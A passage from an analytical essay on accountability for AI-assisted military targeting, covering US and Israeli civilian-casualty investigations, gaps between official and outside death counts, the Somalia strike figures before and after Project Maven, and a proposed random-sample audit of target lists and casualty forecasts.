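Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. When the military dealt with Barakat's claim, neither he nor NPR knew to ask what the software had detected, with what confidence, or what else the commander knew about the three men. The second review may have found good reasons to fire. Withholding it protects the decision from criticism and prevents outsiders from learning whether any mistake began with the software or with the people who relied on it.

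### Cuts to the staff who investigate

The United States now has far fewer people to do this work. Congress requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains commands and helps them learn from past mistakes. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* reports that the centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Two defence officials said the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike. Central Command's civilian harm team fell from ten people to one.

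The effects were visible during the war on Iran. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. He knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation after US forces had used 13,629 munitions. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran that reportedly harmed civilians, which is too many for one person to check, and some of those reports may be wrong.

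The Pentagon also abandoned a database that would have stored casualty assessments in a standard form. According to the DoD Inspector General, it was on track for first use on 1 October 2025 when the Army stopped paying for it. Analysts could have used it to compare hundreds of forecasts with investigators' later findings. The centre has helped develop a Maven tool that gives commanders a fuller picture of civilians near a target, which one official called a "better layer of protection". The tool may well prevent some deaths, but it does not replace the people who would investigate how many occurred.

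Hegseth cut the civilian protection programme against military advice. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that he polled top commanders in 2025 and they all wanted to keep the programme intact. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it.

### Why wrong strikes go uncounted

When an army audits a strike, it usually starts from its own record of whom it meant to kill. On 1 April 2018 a US aircraft struck near El Burr in Somalia, and Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead (The Intercept, 2019). In 2025, seven years after the strike and after civil society groups had sent more information, the command reviewed the footage with new methods, interviewed more people and added a teenage boy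 to the civilian dead. If he was one of the original five, most of the people it first called terrorists were civilians.

Recording the dead as fighters by default can make an inaccurate target list look highly accurate. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, 100 of them on men who were not lawful targets, and counts every man it aimed at as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise. If families and journalists prove five cases, the records will show an error rate of 0.5 percent instead of 10 percent. A commander who trusts that figure might lower the cut-off. If engineers also retrain the software on those records, the other 95 men become examples of what a fighter's data looks like.

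Definitions can also remove people from the count. The official US total leaves out anyone who gave up civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, which is legally correct if the judgment about that person was correct. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) points out that the total also includes no deaths from American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The government calls the people on the boats "narco-terrorists", and the command responsible reported no civilian casualties for 2025.

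Some civilian deaths are never investigated. A Rainforest Journalism Fund article quotes a man who watched live video of a mission against al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, and knew that it had killed civilians. He expected to go before a board, but "nothing came of it". The article also cites a 2020 study that found most incidents since 2001 had gone uninvestigated.

The table compares official counts of civilian deaths with outside ones.

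| Campaign | Official count | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, against Islamic State | 1,417 | At least 8,300 (Airwars) |
| Somalia, as of 2025 | 5 | 91–167 (Airwars) |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 | 208 (Costs of War), at least 224 (Airwars) |

The first row comes from Airwars and the second from Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. The Costs of War project at Brown University produced the count of 208, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The official figure for Yemen is about three-quarters of that count, while the Somalia figure is at most about a twentieth of Airwars' range. One likely reason for the gap is that the three Yemen strikes were large and well known, while a strike that kills one or two people in a remote district can easily go unnoticed.

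Outside monitors make mistakes too. The Pentagon says that monitors' information can be incomplete or inaccurate, and that they lack the Pentagon's intelligence and planning data. A grieving family may also have reasons to deny that a son was a fighter. But Airwars's range for deaths in Somalia covers only the 37 of 99 alleged incidents that US forces had confirmed or at least two credible sources had reported. Including all 99 would have given 244 to 407 deaths. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn, 2026) concludes that the Pentagon has still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

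### Israel's inquiries and its database of the dead

Israel's main check after a strike is the General Staff's fact-finding mechanism, set up in 2014. Officers from outside the chain of command collect evidence on exceptional incidents and pass it to the military's top lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The mechanism can examine how officers identified a target or forecast casualties in a particular strike, but it can't measure what share of a target list is wrong, because it looks only at incidents that somebody has flagged as exceptional.

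Israeli inquiries can be fast. After Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in April 2024, the military published findings within days, dismissed two officers and reprimanded others. The victims included foreigners who worked for a well-known organisation that knew where its cars had been. The family of a man bombed at home as an alleged junior militant has much less evidence, and the military has a file listing him as a fighter.

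In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that allowed a rough check on the whole campaign. As of May 2025 it listed by name about 8,900 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The named fighters were about 17 percent of that total, and the three outlets inferred that roughly 83 percent of the dead were civilians.

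The military did not dispute the figures when +972 and Local Call first asked about them. It later told The Guardian that figures in the article were incorrect, but did not say which ones or provide others.

The 17 percent figure strongly suggests that the campaign killed many civilians rather than few, but it does not measure the civilian share of the dead. Some fighters died unidentified, and others were never in the database. Even if the army had killed twice as many fighters as it could name, they would make up only about a third of the dead. The database could also overcount fighters by including men who were wrongly listed. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the share would fall to 15 percent. The count covers ground fighting and shelling as well as strikes on nominated targets, so it does not give Lavender's error rate or show how often officers used the full bystander limit.

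### Inspectors general, Congress and the courts

Inspectors general can demand documents and interview staff, and they don't work for the commander they are examining. Allam reports that the Trump administration fired several of them. The Pentagon inspector general's office still published a critical evaluation in May 2026. It found that the Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan by the September 2025 deadline, although seven had been mostly complete in February 2025.

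The evaluation also shows that self-reporting can be unreliable. Commands entered their own progress in a tracking tool, and an official told the inspectors that its data was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had verified the commands' reports, but the inspectors couldn't access the tool to confirm this. The inspectors recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan to comply with federal law on civilian casualties. The under secretary for policy did not agree that it needed one, so the recommendation remained unresolved. The inspectors checked whether offices, rules and training existed, but did not estimate how often targets were wrong.

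Congress can require records by law. It ordered a department-wide policy on civilian harm in 2018, according to Just Security, and it also requires the annual casualty count. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the latest count came with praise for the military's "strong record of compliance" while the government was dismantling the offices that protect civilians. The *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Senator Reed's office, called the Yemen strikes the deadliest such incidents in decades until Minab. That seems to overlook the 2017 bomb in Mosul, which killed more people than any one of the three.

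Individual members of Congress can request information but cannot compel its release. On 13 July 2026, more than two dozen senators demanded that the Pentagon release its unclassified findings on the Minab strike within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. It had started in March, and investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Eleven days after the senators' letter, Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth how analysts report doubts about a target and what review follows. These are better questions for an audit than who carried out the strike, because the answers would apply to every file in the database.

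Courts have done little to test American thresholds. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over two Yemeni men killed by a US drone five years earlier, holding that the decision to strike was a political question that judges could not review. Israel's Supreme Court went further in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which called for an independent investigation after each attack, including how accurately the attackers had identified the target. If the Israeli army had investigated every strike on a man from Lavender's list in this way, it would know what share of those strikes had targeted the wrong person, but no such set of investigations is public.

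### What the Somalia figures can show

Outside monitors can at least compare strikes before and after a system is introduced. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, does this for alleged US strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures.

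| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19.

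These numbers do not isolate the effect of AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI. The difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 could also be chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four if the risk had not changed.

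Maven may have contributed to civilian deaths by causing more mistakes per strike, or by finding more targets, so that US forces struck more often and killed more civilians at the same error rate. The rise in strikes fits the second explanation, since finding targets faster was one of Maven's aims, but it fits the looser rules equally well. To separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it.

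The figures are more useful as evidence against Palantir's claim, made to Airwars and The Intercept, that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Any reduction in harm it brought about in Somalia was too small to outweigh everything else that changed. Manson's book reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, so a large benefit would be surprising. Today's models are much better, and nobody can judge them by the figures from these four years.

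A similar comparison would be harder now because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. US forces had carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, according to DeCamp in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

### A workable audit

An army could check most of its thresholds with methods that factories and hospitals use routinely. The main step is to sample files at random, including those that reviewers rejected. If auditors look only at approved files, they can estimate how many mistakes got through but not how many the reviewers caught.

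Suppose software nominates 3,000 targets in a month, and reviewers approve 2,400 and reject 600. Auditors check 300 files from each group and extrapolate the results to the whole group.

| | Lawful targets | Not lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (2,400) | 2,280 | 120 |
| Rejected (600) | 360 | 240 |

Of the software's 3,000 nominations, 360 (12 percent) were not lawful targets. Reviewers caught two-thirds of these errors, but 5 percent of the files they approved were still wrong. They also wrongly rejected about 14 percent of the lawful targets. A commander could use these figures to tell whether she needs better software or better review. At two hours per file, the audit would take five analysts 30 eight-hour days.

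The auditors must not see the software's score or the reviewer's decision, because they may defer to either one. They also need evidence that the software did not use. Two auditors should independently check some of the same files to measure how often they disagree. Auditors should be free to answer "can't tell" and should report those cases separately. If 15 of the 300 approved files were wrong and another 45 were undecidable, the error rate could be from 5 to 20 percent. Given the presumption of civilian status, the army should not count all 45 as fighters.

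Auditors should draw extra files from just above the cut-off, because a general sample usually includes too few of them to be informative. They could use the software's logs of review times to check whether reviewers who spent ten minutes on a file caught more mistakes than those who spent one. If not, the army might need better evidence in the files rather than longer checks.

Forecasts of civilian deaths need a separate test after the strikes. Investigators could choose 100 strikes at random, without waiting for complaints, and try to establish who died. Suppose planners had forecast 150 civilian deaths in those strikes and investigators found 240. The actual toll would be 1.6 times the forecast, and a limit of ten bystander deaths would, on average, have allowed 16. Where investigators can't visit, they could use phone interviews, hospital and burial records, satellite images and monitors'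 files. They will miss some deaths, so they should also report how many strikes they could not resolve.

The auditors should report to someone who can suspend the list. If they report to the commander who needs more targets, that commander may replace them after a bad audit result. The US rule that casualty assessors must not have taken part in the strike is a good start, but their assessment still goes to a commander for approval.

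### The secrecy objection

Armies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If fighters learned that changing phones often raises a person's score, they would keep the same phone or pass their old ones to other people. If they learned the bystander limit, they could always keep more civilians than that nearby. An audit file could also expose an informant.

The army can publish audit results without publishing the thresholds. Knowing that 5 percent of approved files in a sample of 300 were wrong would not help a fighter stay off the list. The army could publish how far its forecasts of civilian harm were from the outcomes and keep the harm limit classified. It could also delay publication by six months, by which time the cut-off may have changed. Auditors with security clearances and a small number of legislators would see the full files.

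Militaries already publish comparable material. The Pentagon's inspector general released its May 2026 evaluation with some passages blacked out. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the Navy released much of what it learned about Aegis, although ships still relied on the system. Africa Command published its civilian-harm assessments until 2025.

A published error rate would give an enemy material for propaganda, but without one the public will rely on outside counts, which the Pentagon considers incomplete. An army that believes a monitor has exaggerated its mistakes could respond with an error rate measured from a random sample.

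Redaction is harder to deal with, because the officials who decide what is secret may be the ones the figure would embarrass. When the Biden administration's strike rules came out, the standard for identifying a target was among the blacked-out words. Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying, before the results are known, which ones the army must publish.
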